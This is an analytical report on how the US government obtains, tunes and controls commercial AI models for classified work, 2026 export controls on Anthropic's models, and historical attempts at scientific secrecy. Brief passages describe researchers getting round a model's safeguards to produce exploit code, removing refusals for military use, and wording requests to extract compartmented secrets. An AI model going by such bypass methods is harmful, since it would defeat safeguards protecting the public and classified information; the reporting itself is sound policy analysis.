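In May 2026 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists eight companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight agreed to provide resources for networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use". Several mainly supply chips or data centres, so the Pentagon was buying computing capacity as well as models. It did not say which models it would get, when they would be in use or what limits the companies had set.

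GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial chatbots, is a separate project and handles only unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Grok and ChatGPT were added on 31 August 2026 with approval for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive but unclassified data. Staff use the military version of ChatGPT for planning documents, logistics and travel forms. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, but a dispute over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons prevented it.

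The Pentagon said in May that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil in five months. That count includes people who tried it once. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had also told every member of the department to log in, so the count partly reflects people following that instruction.

Later figures for GenAI.mil do not fit together well. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* reports 1.5 million daily users. But in September James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026). Two days after Harper's article, Graham (2026) reported an official's claim that the platform had more than 2 million users in one week. Mazol may have been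 repeating an old number, since Fortune (2026) had published the same 1.7 million three weeks earlier.

The tools that GenAI.mil replaced are better evidence than the number of users. Mazol said that when the administration took office, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. The Pentagon's chief AI office, CDAO, is also retiring GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, and moving its data to GenAI.mil, starting with Gemini. In both cases, the Pentagon built its own tools and then chose commercial ones.

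### What the companies agreed to in 2025

The Pentagon began buying frontier models a year before the memorandum. On 14 July 2025, CDAO (2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The announcement gave few details. The Intercept's lawsuit later produced more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily blacked out, which Biddle describes.

All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses that included combat, intelligence and logistics. Each also agreed to give the Pentagon access to its best language models, brief officials on how those models performed, and predict where the technology was heading. Company engineers and policy experts would join officials in simulated crises. In return, the Pentagon could share test data, briefings on its operations and threats, and its plans for using AI. It hoped this exchange would help refine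 frontier models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

The terms suggest that the Pentagon thought the companies knew more about frontier AI than it did. It wanted their forecasts partly "to avoid strategic surprise", and it would probably not have bought them for that purpose from companies that were behind a secret government programme. But the exchange also gave the companies the means to make military versions that ordinary customers would not see. The Pentagon later added deliverables to the contracts, and the government blacked out their descriptions.

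The request for "minimal refusal rates" appears in a document about "OpenAI Mission Models", which are designed for national security. Ordinary ChatGPT refuses some military requests, and it declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes. OpenAI says the document was a draft and that it rejected the wording. Biddle reports that a government lawyer confirmed the document as the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. The Pentagon now says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase.

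The contract of 27 February 2026 for classified networks has a section with the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The papers are good evidence that somebody at the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses, but they do not show whether OpenAI supplied one.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

The Pentagon first needs somewhere to run the model. An ordinary AI cloud consists of shared machines that customers reach over the internet. Classified work needs machines in a building approved for the data, with cleared staff and no link to the public internet (The Next Web, 2026).

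The company then supplies a copy of the weights, either by installing it in a secure part of a cloud provider's data centres or by delivering it to a government computer, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. Claude reached defence networks through a 2024 deal with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, a company that makes data software for armed forces. Unless somebody retrains the copy, it is the same model that the public uses. But a copy on an isolated network does not update itself, so each new version has to go through the same process. The June memorandum may slow that process, because agencies must ensure that no company can materially change a model the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

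Someone may then tune the model by continuing its training on selected examples, which shifts its weights slightly. Tuning can teach the model military abbreviations and report formats, or make it refuse fewer requests. Its general ability still comes mostly from the company's much larger original training run.

Staff next connect the model to secret documents, usually by a method called retrieval. German gives the example of an analyst who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. A program searches a library that holds only documents she is allowed to read, picks the passages closest in meaning to her question and gives them to the model with the question. The model uses those passages to write an answer. The system can then erase the exchange, and the model's weights never change.

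The company and the government can also change what the model is allowed to do. Companies train models to refuse some requests, run separate programs called classifiers to screen what goes in and out, and forbid certain uses by contract. OpenAI says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon may use its models for "all lawful purposes", but that OpenAI will run its own classifiers and keep cleared engineers involved. It also says it will supply the models only through the cloud, not on devices in the field, and will not provide "guardrails off" versions.

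Outsiders can check only part of this account. OpenAI published some of the contract's language, but the government blacked out a section on "System Oversight" in the version Biddle obtained. The Google and xAI papers released so far contain no such section, but the government has not released those companies' contracts for classified networks.

The last step is to connect tools. A model that can search files, read an inbox or run as an agent (a program that carries out several steps on its own) is far more useful than the same model in a chat window. Two users with identical weights could therefore get very different amounts of work done.

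The delay between public and government use has varied widely. In May 2024 Microsoft said it had put a generative model on a system with no internet connection for top-secret work, which Fortune (2024) reports as a first for a major language model. That was about a year and a half after the public got ChatGPT. By contrast, o3 reached Los Alamos about a month after its public release in April 2025.

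Unclassified access has sometimes taken longer. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February. In June, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a new date, but staff didn't get access until 31 August, nearly seven months after the announcement. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing. Physically moving the weights seems to be the fastest step, at least when a laboratory has a computer ready.

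### Training a model on secrets

Retrieval lets a model use secret documents without being trained on them. In early 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon planned to go further and let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained in an accredited data centre, and the Pentagon would still own the data. Company staff would see the data only in rare cases, and only with a clearance. The Pentagon intended to test the training first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

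This could produce a model that is better than any public one at some military tasks, because no other customer has the data. It would also weaken the compartments that agencies use to limit who knows what. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs a company that prepares documents for AI systems, told German that an analyst who works on Iraq should not read reports from secret agents in China. If her AI assistant had learned everything the agency knows, she could ask it for the agents' real names.

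With retrieval, the system can check a user's permissions before the model sees a document. Training a model on the documents instead spreads their information across the same weights, so there is no separate file to lock. Developers can teach the model to refuse questions about documents the user isn't cleared to see, but a cleverly worded request may still get an answer.

An agency could instead train a separate model for each compartment. But many people have access to more than one, and ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. Even if the agency needed models for only a few dozen of these, it would have to train, test and update each one on scarce secure machines. The models trained on the most sensitive secrets would have the fewest users. The Pentagon will therefore probably start with material that many cleared staff may already see. Raymond has a commercial interest because his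 company sells part of the retrieval alternative, but the problem he describes follows from how need-to-know works.

### What the government may have that nobody else does

Secret data is a good reason to expect the government to lead in some narrow tasks. No company can buy the American archive of classified satellite images, so a model trained on it might find camouflaged missile launchers better than any commercial product. The Decoder notes that earlier contracts for training models covered image recognition, so building such a model would be a modest extension of what the Pentagon already does. A lead in recognising launchers would not give the government a better general model, and officials might still use a commercial one to write reports on the launchers.

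Software for breaking into computers is harder to judge, because governments have the most reason to hide it. Poulson reports that OpenAI won a $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military command that attacks and defends networks. That would not pay for a new frontier model, but Cyber Command's staff could let an existing one search a target's software for weeks, remove most of its refusals and combine its findings with flaws they already knew. A lead gained this way could last for years without outsiders noticing, as IBM's lead in differential cryptanalysis did.

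Military-tuned models may also do things that the public versions will not. A model that answers questions about choosing targets is more useful to a targeting officer than one that refuses, even if it is no better at reasoning. Part of any lead that classified models have would therefore come from what the company permits rather than from a technical breakthrough.

Some uses become known only long after they begin. Poulson says Anthropic had worked with the CIA and an Australian intelligence agency since at least late 2023, and that his publication was the first to reveal it. Biddle cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US command for the Middle East used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* mentions reports that the military used Claude in the capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro.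 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory paid a generative AI company more than $100,000. When reporters asked for the records, the lab released them with whole pages redacted.

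The secrecy in these cases is well supported, but it is poor evidence that classified AI is better, because the model doing the secret work may be the one that anybody can buy. Still, a commercial model with secret data, fewer refusals and special tools could do things that an ordinary customer's copy can't. The government may therefore be ahead in its systems for particular missions even if the public has the same underlying model or a newer one.

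### Signs that the government is behind

An anonymous official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it covers only unclassified work. The official blamed missing connections more than weak models. GenAI.mil could not connect to other software or work inside an email inbox, and the official could not build agents on it. Harper reports that staff had built 100,000 agents by April, so the official may have lacked a feature that others had, or may have meant something more capable by "agents".

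Users of Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence system, may have a better experience. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much more than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was replacing Claude at the time, so he had a reason to praise its competitors.

He was more frank about the Pentagon's dependence on a single company's model, and said that if that company had fallen behind, the armed forces would have too. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other commercial suppliers. A better model of its own would have reduced the need to do that.

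The armed forces sometimes choose a weaker model on purpose. Sherman Williams, an investor in defence start-ups, told Defense One (2026) that a model 85 per cent as capable as the best one is more useful if it runs where communications are cut off and soldiers cannot reach a distant data centre. The start-ups he describes adapt open models for classified use rather than compete with OpenAI in training. Williams profits if they succeed, but the trade-off is real. In *Securing Intelligence*, a report for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) also argue for systems with no outside connection, on security grounds.

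A government could pretend to be behind in order to hide a lead. Governments have played down their abilities before, which is a fair reason to distrust speeches but a weaker reason to distrust the rest of the evidence. The Pentagon spent months moving classified work between commercial suppliers, and the most detailed contract terms came out because a news organisation sued for them. Faking this would be elaborate and expensive. But a few officials could run a better secret model while everyone else used commercial ones, which would require no such deception.

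### Money, chips and staff

The US government could afford to build frontier models. Biddle puts the Pentagon's annual budget at nearly a trillion dollars, while the four 2025 contracts together cost at most $800 million. If they all last two years, as OpenAI's does, that is about 0.04 per cent of the budget each year. It is also small compared with what the companies earn from commercial customers. The Pentagon therefore buys models more because they are hard to build than because it lacks money, although part of its budget is secret and could include other AI spending.

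Chips are a bigger obstacle. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, describes a computer for training government language models that has 248 NVIDIA H100 chips. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took about 31 million hours of computing on H100s. MITRE's machine would have to run continuously for about 14 years to do the same, and the companies have trained much more capable models since.

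The government has better machines than MITRE's. The Energy Department's largest supercomputers, which simulate nuclear weapons, contain tens of thousands of chips. One of them could probably train a model like Llama 3.1 within months, but the laboratories would have to put aside a lot of other work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, says his department is short of computing power even for using AI: "We don't have the capacity." He wants staff to use smaller models when those are good enough.

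This could change. In the June memorandum, Trump ordered a plan for new high-security AI computing centres. Leicht counted the absence of large chip purchases as evidence against a hidden frontier programme. Once the centres exist, that evidence will be much weaker, because the government will have an ordinary reason to own many AI chips in buildings that outsiders cannot visit.

The government is also short of people. The memorandum tells agencies to use special pay and hiring powers to attract AI specialists, and to set up a reserve of outside experts. Under the February contract, OpenAI will place engineers with military units to help staff use the system. Leicht found no major researchers working on a secret frontier programme, but a team that only tunes a commercial model would be harder to spot because its members could stay on a company's payroll.

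### What is secret, and how certain that is

The United States mostly hides how its military uses general-purpose AI models. The public knows the suppliers and the types of network, and has learned of a few operations through the press. It knows much less about which units use the models, for which decisions, and how often people overrule them.

The performance of classified models is also largely secret. The Pentagon publishes numbers of users and agents but seems to publish no error rates for these models, so even an official who was sure they worked well could not prove it to the public. How the systems work is only partly secret. Customers know a good deal about the commercial models they are built on, but the extra training and the changes to what the models refuse to do are redacted in the contracts.

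The government often advertises its military AI systems, but it may hide particular ones. The chance that it secretly has a general-purpose model better than the best commercial ones looks small, perhaps one in twenty, because building one would take too many chips and researchers to hide easily. This rough estimate excludes undisclosed models inside AI companies, which officials might see before customers do. The government more likely than not leads in recognising objects in secret images. The public evidence on hacking tools is too thin for even a rough estimate.

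The uncertainty will probably grow. Mazol said in September that the Pentagon would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes. The models in those programmes may come from well-known companies, but outsiders would have no list of the programmes using them.

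## Can a government pull commercial AI into secrecy?

The US government can stop a company from selling an AI model, at least for a few weeks, but there is no public evidence that it has made a commercial model secret. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch. By then the whole industry knew about them, and the government lifted its controls later that month. Earlier attempts to make privately produced knowledge secret also mostly failed, though for reasons that apply only partly to AI.

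### Cryptographers and the hydrogen bomb

After academics published public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1977, the NSA found it had few ways to stop them from publishing more. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, that members who presented cryptography papers at its conferences might be breaking arms export rules. He wrote as a private member, and the agency denied any part in it. Two students of Stanford professor Martin Hellman were due to speak at a symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought a long court case would hurt the students more than it would hurt a tenured professor, so Hellman read out their papers while they stood beside him, and the government prosecuted nobody.

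In April 1978 the Patent Office put secrecy orders on a cipher device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had designed in Seattle. Davida's university protested, newspapers took up both cases, and the government withdrew the orders within six months. That May, Justice Department lawyers also advised the president's science adviser that using the arms-export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas would be unconstitutional.

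The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended that authors send cryptography papers to the agency before publishing them. Authors could refuse any changes the NSA requested. Davida sat on the group and dissented. Some researchers took part, but public research in the field kept growing.

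Companies that sold to the government were more likely to comply with voluntary requests. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox, a large federal supplier, not to publish two ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, and Xerox agreed. A copy sent out for review reached the privacy campaigner John Gilmore, who posted it online. Controls on products lasted longer than controls on papers. Through most of the 1990s American firms needed a licence to export software with strong encryption, and many sold foreigners a weaker version. The government largely dropped this requirement in 2000, after companies complained about lost sales and campaigners sued on free speech grounds.

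The government went further in 1979, when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political monthly in Wisconsin, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, had worked out the basic design from encyclopedias, interviews and tours of weapons factories. Officials argued that the design was "born secret" under the Atomic Energy Act even though Morland had never seen a classified document, and on 26 March Judge Robert Warren barred publication.

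While the magazine appealed, opponents of the ban looked for the same facts. One researcher found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a Californian programmer, described the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, the government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue. The ban had lasted about six months. No appeal court ruled on whether the government can stop someone from publishing a nuclear secret they worked out from public information.

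In both disputes the government was trying to silence people who wanted to publish, did not work for it and could often show that others already knew the same thing. Each attempt also drew attention to what it was meant to hide. An AI company, by contrast, already wants to keep its weights and training methods secret. It also needs chips that few organisations can afford and, like Xerox, may not want to annoy a large customer. A government letter to an AI company can therefore achieve much more than the letter to the engineers' society did.

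### Models that companies keep to themselves

AI companies already hide their newest models for a while without any government telling them to. *Under the Radar*, an article from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026. The figure is hard to check because outsiders cannot test a model they do not know about. The institute's example is OpenAI's o3, which the company released four months after announcing it in December 2024, but that delay does not show how long staff had been using the model before the announcement.

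Two months is a short lead compared with GCHQ's six and a half years with public-key cryptography. However, AI models improve much faster than ciphers did in the 1970s, and a company can extend its lead by having staff write code and run experiments with the new model before anybody else has it. The institute cites Anthropic's report that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's production code, and that the average employee produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as before 2025.

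Companies have several reasons to wait before releasing or announcing a new model. They need time to train it to refuse harmful requests and to test whether users can get round the refusals. They also need to make it cheap enough to run for millions of people, which can mean building new infrastructure. Announcing the model may make rivals speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings.

Fear of misuse can keep a model from the public for much longer. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic put Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, on general sale, but released Mythos 5, which has fewer, only to selected partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch. The America First Policy Institute thinks restricted releases like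 this are probably widening the gap between what company staff can use and what the public can.

In all these cases, the company hides its models, and the institute complains that it hides them from the government as well. If the secrecy argument were right, we would expect the reverse. The companies also have a strong reason to end the secrecy, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers.

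### Executive Order 14409

By the end of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, see major models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. That month Trump dropped a draft order that would have required a 90-day review of new models. *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the investor David Sacks, who had run AI policy for Trump, was among those who persuaded him that the order would help Chinese competitors.

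The order Trump signed on 2 June, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is milder. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of what a model can do in attacking or defending computers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies can then choose to do three things:

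- ask the government whether a model they are developing is covered;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model;
- help the government choose those partners.

Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The government can classify the tests because it creates them, but it ordinarily cannot classify a company's own model. Keeping the tests secret prevents a rival state from learning from them which abilities the NSA considers dangerous, and prevents a developer from training a model to score just below the threshold. But it also means a company cannot work out for itself whether its model is covered. In the European Union, by contrast, the criteria for classifying AI systems by risk are public, as Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier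 Models* (2026) points out.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, stresses that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so its director will judge the danger of models that his own staff may want to use.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies two further problems. Developers can decline to take part, which would leave gaps, and collecting sensitive details about models on federal computers would give hackers a new target.

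### The June 2026 export controls

Ten days after the order, the government stopped relying on voluntary cooperation. On 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. It could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody.

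The dispute began with a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that other public models could find the same flaws. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models it tested, and nothing the government published contradicts it.

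According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department based the controls on its power over emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm doubts that either covers this case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export, and Congress is considering a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls soon afterwards, so it may avoid a ruling, as it did on the Damnjanovics' free-speech claim.

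The government kept its reasoning private. It used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip exporters and does not publish them, but it had never used one this broadly. Some observers suspected that officials were singling Anthropic out, because the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to (S&P Global, 2026).

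On 26 June Commerce Secretary Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the list appears only as "Annex A". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. In return Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models, quick reports of serious attempts to bypass its safeguards, and computing power for government research. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

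### OpenAI's restricted launch

In late June the White House asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. About 20 companies received it on 26 June, and everybody else could use it from 9 July.

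OpenAI agreed to the arrangement and called it voluntary, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from people who need them.

### The framework nobody outside can read

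On 4 August officials presented the voluntary framework to AI companies at the White House, and the companies that attended agreed to it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The government had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

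Most of what outsiders know about Washington's AI rulebook comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the rules apply to closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said neither term had a clear definition. Companies can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, and officials want it as close to its final form as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where detailed records show who uses it and the company's own employees have limited access. If that is accurate, a company would lose some use of its best model while the government examined it.

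The framework seems to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. That would exempt the Chinese models that worry Washington most. It may also hurt American companies that release weights, since customers might prefer a closed model that looks government-approved. Outsiders can't judge how serious this is without reading the rules, and Stan (2026) complains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read them are the big ones.

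Criticism has come from the left and the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition letter to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". That slightly overstates the case, because companies can legally ignore the scheme, but in June the government showed that it has a harsher tool for companies it does not trust. Officials could publish the rules and keep the test questions secret, as examination boards do, and none has publicly explained why they did not.

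On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed a separate voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government announced that accord publicly.

### Three ways to reach undisclosed models

The June controls named two models, so they did not cover a successor. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor in late June. Anthropic's foreign employees could presumably use it while they were barred from using the older Mythos 5. The institute calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole" and proposes three ways to close it. All three would apply to any model that matched or beat its company's previous best on the classified tests, whether or not the company planned to release it.

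The mildest option is to extend the voluntary framework to undisclosed models. This needs no new law, because officials would only have to interpret the order's phrase "under development" broadly. But companies could still refuse, and the August framework suggests a narrower reading, since officials reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready for launch.

Alternatively, the president could require the leading companies to give agencies such as the NSA and the Treasury immediate access to their models. This would close the gap most fully but has the most serious drawbacks. In his June order, Trump disclaimed any power to require approval, and companies would probably challenge an access requirement in court, even though it demands less. Laboratories train new versions constantly, so they might have to make a new submission after each small improvement. More copies or connections would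 also give spies more places to attack, and the institute itself worries about the theft of undisclosed models.

The last option is a regular report, perhaps monthly, on the abilities of a company's best undisclosed model, the computing power it uses and any known security weaknesses. A 2023 executive order by Biden required some reporting on large training runs until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Reports would cost little and would not put more copies of the weights at risk. However, the companies would be assessing their own models, and the NSA could not use a score to find and repair the flaws that a model could exploit.

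Reporting looks like the best place to start, because the government would learn whether the gap is two months or ten before it demanded anything more intrusive. Under all three options, companies would share their secrets with the government, but the public would learn nothing new.

### A secret state project

Some writers expect the government to take over the most advanced AI work. The best-known case is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do. He expected companies to join more or less voluntarily, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon, and a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

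Aschenbrenner thought that China would steal the companies' secrets unless the government protected them, and that no start-up should control a technology that could decide a war. He also argued that a dangerous period of very fast progress would need a clear chain of command. If the race models described earlier are right, a single project would also stop American laboratories from cutting corners to beat one another, although they might still cut corners to beat China.

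Others have since made the comparison with the Manhattan Project without calling for the same secrecy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on it to reach AGI, with long-term contracts for AI and cloud companies. Trump made the same comparison in November 2025 when he launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme for using AI in science, but he announced it publicly and invited companies to take part. In 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared AI's abilities to "digital nuclear weapons" to describe the danger, but did not propose a state project.

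The New York Times article points out that the nuclear comparison fails because nuclear weapons belonged only to states, whereas private companies build AI and sell it to everybody. A government that made this work secret would have to replace the revenue from those customers. It would also lose staff. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, and many could not get a security clearance quickly. The Manhattan Project relied on refugees such as Fermi and Szilard, so the government could make exceptions, but those scientists had fewer other employers to choose from in 1942.

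Secrecy might also delay rivals only briefly. American experts estimate that China's most advanced models are perhaps six months or less behind America's, and Chinese companies publish model weights that anyone can use. If the leading American laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, that would alert other countries, as the missing fission papers alerted Flerov.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging the laboratories would concentrate too much power. They were unsure whether it would improve security, since a single project would be a more attractive target. There is also a legal obstacle, since in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

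Security is the strongest argument for a state project, but the government can act on it without owning anything. In the June memorandum, Trump told agencies to help companies protect their data centres and models. Nationalisation is less likely than companies doing some of their most sensitive work in guarded buildings, with government help, and still selling the results. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, but the events of 2026 look more like the government regulating companies through private letters than the start of his project.

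### Secrecy, early access or market control?

The June directive was market control, because it decided who could buy a publicly known product. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 combined market control by agreement with early access for the government, which had been previewing the model for a month. The executive order mainly offers early access. None of these measures hid a model's existence, and Anthropic published more about Fable 5's safeguards after the directive than before it.

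The documented requests and orders also concerned access to models, not the publication of research. No AI finding withheld from publication at a government's request in 2026 has come to light in these episodes. This is limited evidence that none was withheld, since a company that agreed to such a request would have little reason to announce it. Cryptographers told newspapers about their secrecy orders because they wanted to publish, but an AI company that already treats its best methods as trade secrets might welcome a reason not to.

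The government's secrecy about how it uses commercial models extends to Mythos. The NSA was allowed to keep using Mythos on an "experimental" basis after the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products. Current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was testing the model's ability to break into well-protected foreign networks, and one recently departed official said that stopping would be "unilateral disarmament". The government kept secret which networks the NSA was attacking and how well the attacks worked.

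The existing tools could still produce secrecy. Outsiders learned of the June directive because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why two models were no longer available. If the Commerce Department sent the same kind of private letter about an undisclosed model, no customers would need an explanation. The company might accept the restriction in exchange for a government contract, and the NSA could start using the model at once. Nothing suggests this has happened, but the public would probably not know if it had.

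## How can outsiders find out what a state is hiding?

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in an air reconnaissance squadron, concluded that other countries were secretly working on an atomic bomb, because their scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Such papers had appeared regularly before the war, but he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published one for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes how he wrote to leading scientists, officials and Stalin.

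Flerov was right about Britain and the United States, but the missing papers were weaker evidence than he thought. American physicists began censoring themselves in 1940, two years before the army took over the bomb project, so at first the gap in the journals meant only that scientists were worried about a bomb. German physicists had gone quiet too, yet Germany never came close to building one. Outsiders also could not tell from the gap how large the American project was or which design its scientists favoured.

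Spies can find out some of what a state is hiding. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet agents reported the British and American atomic bomb work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, so Stalin's government did not depend on Flerov's letters to learn of it. In October 1944 Boris Merkulov, who ran the Soviet state security service, was still reporting on efforts to learn more about uranium work abroad (*Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria*, 1944).

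Flerov looked for what a government cannot hide. It can lock up documents, but a large project also needs specialists, money, materials and buildings. Outsiders can look for these, or for the gaps they leave elsewhere. American satellites settled the missile-gap dispute this way. Any single sign may have an innocent explanation, so analysts look for several that support the same conclusion.

### Chips

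Large AI projects need specialised chips that only a few companies make. A big purchase shows roughly how much computing the buyer can do, though not what the computing is for. A military can hide its purchases by using intermediaries, or avoid them by renting time on somebody else's machines.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), seem to have hidden purchases of American chips by using shell firms and describing servers as Chinese. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records for WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese firms. He traced a network of 374 companies, some of them shell firms, and found records that described servers containing American chips as Chinese. According to WireScreen, 177 of the records include Nvidia's A100, which the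 United States barred from sale to China in October 2022.

These records are better evidence of what the PLA wanted than of what it received. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* cautions that they do not show whether restricted chips reached the military, and WireScreen found failed tenders and shortages.

### Power and buildings

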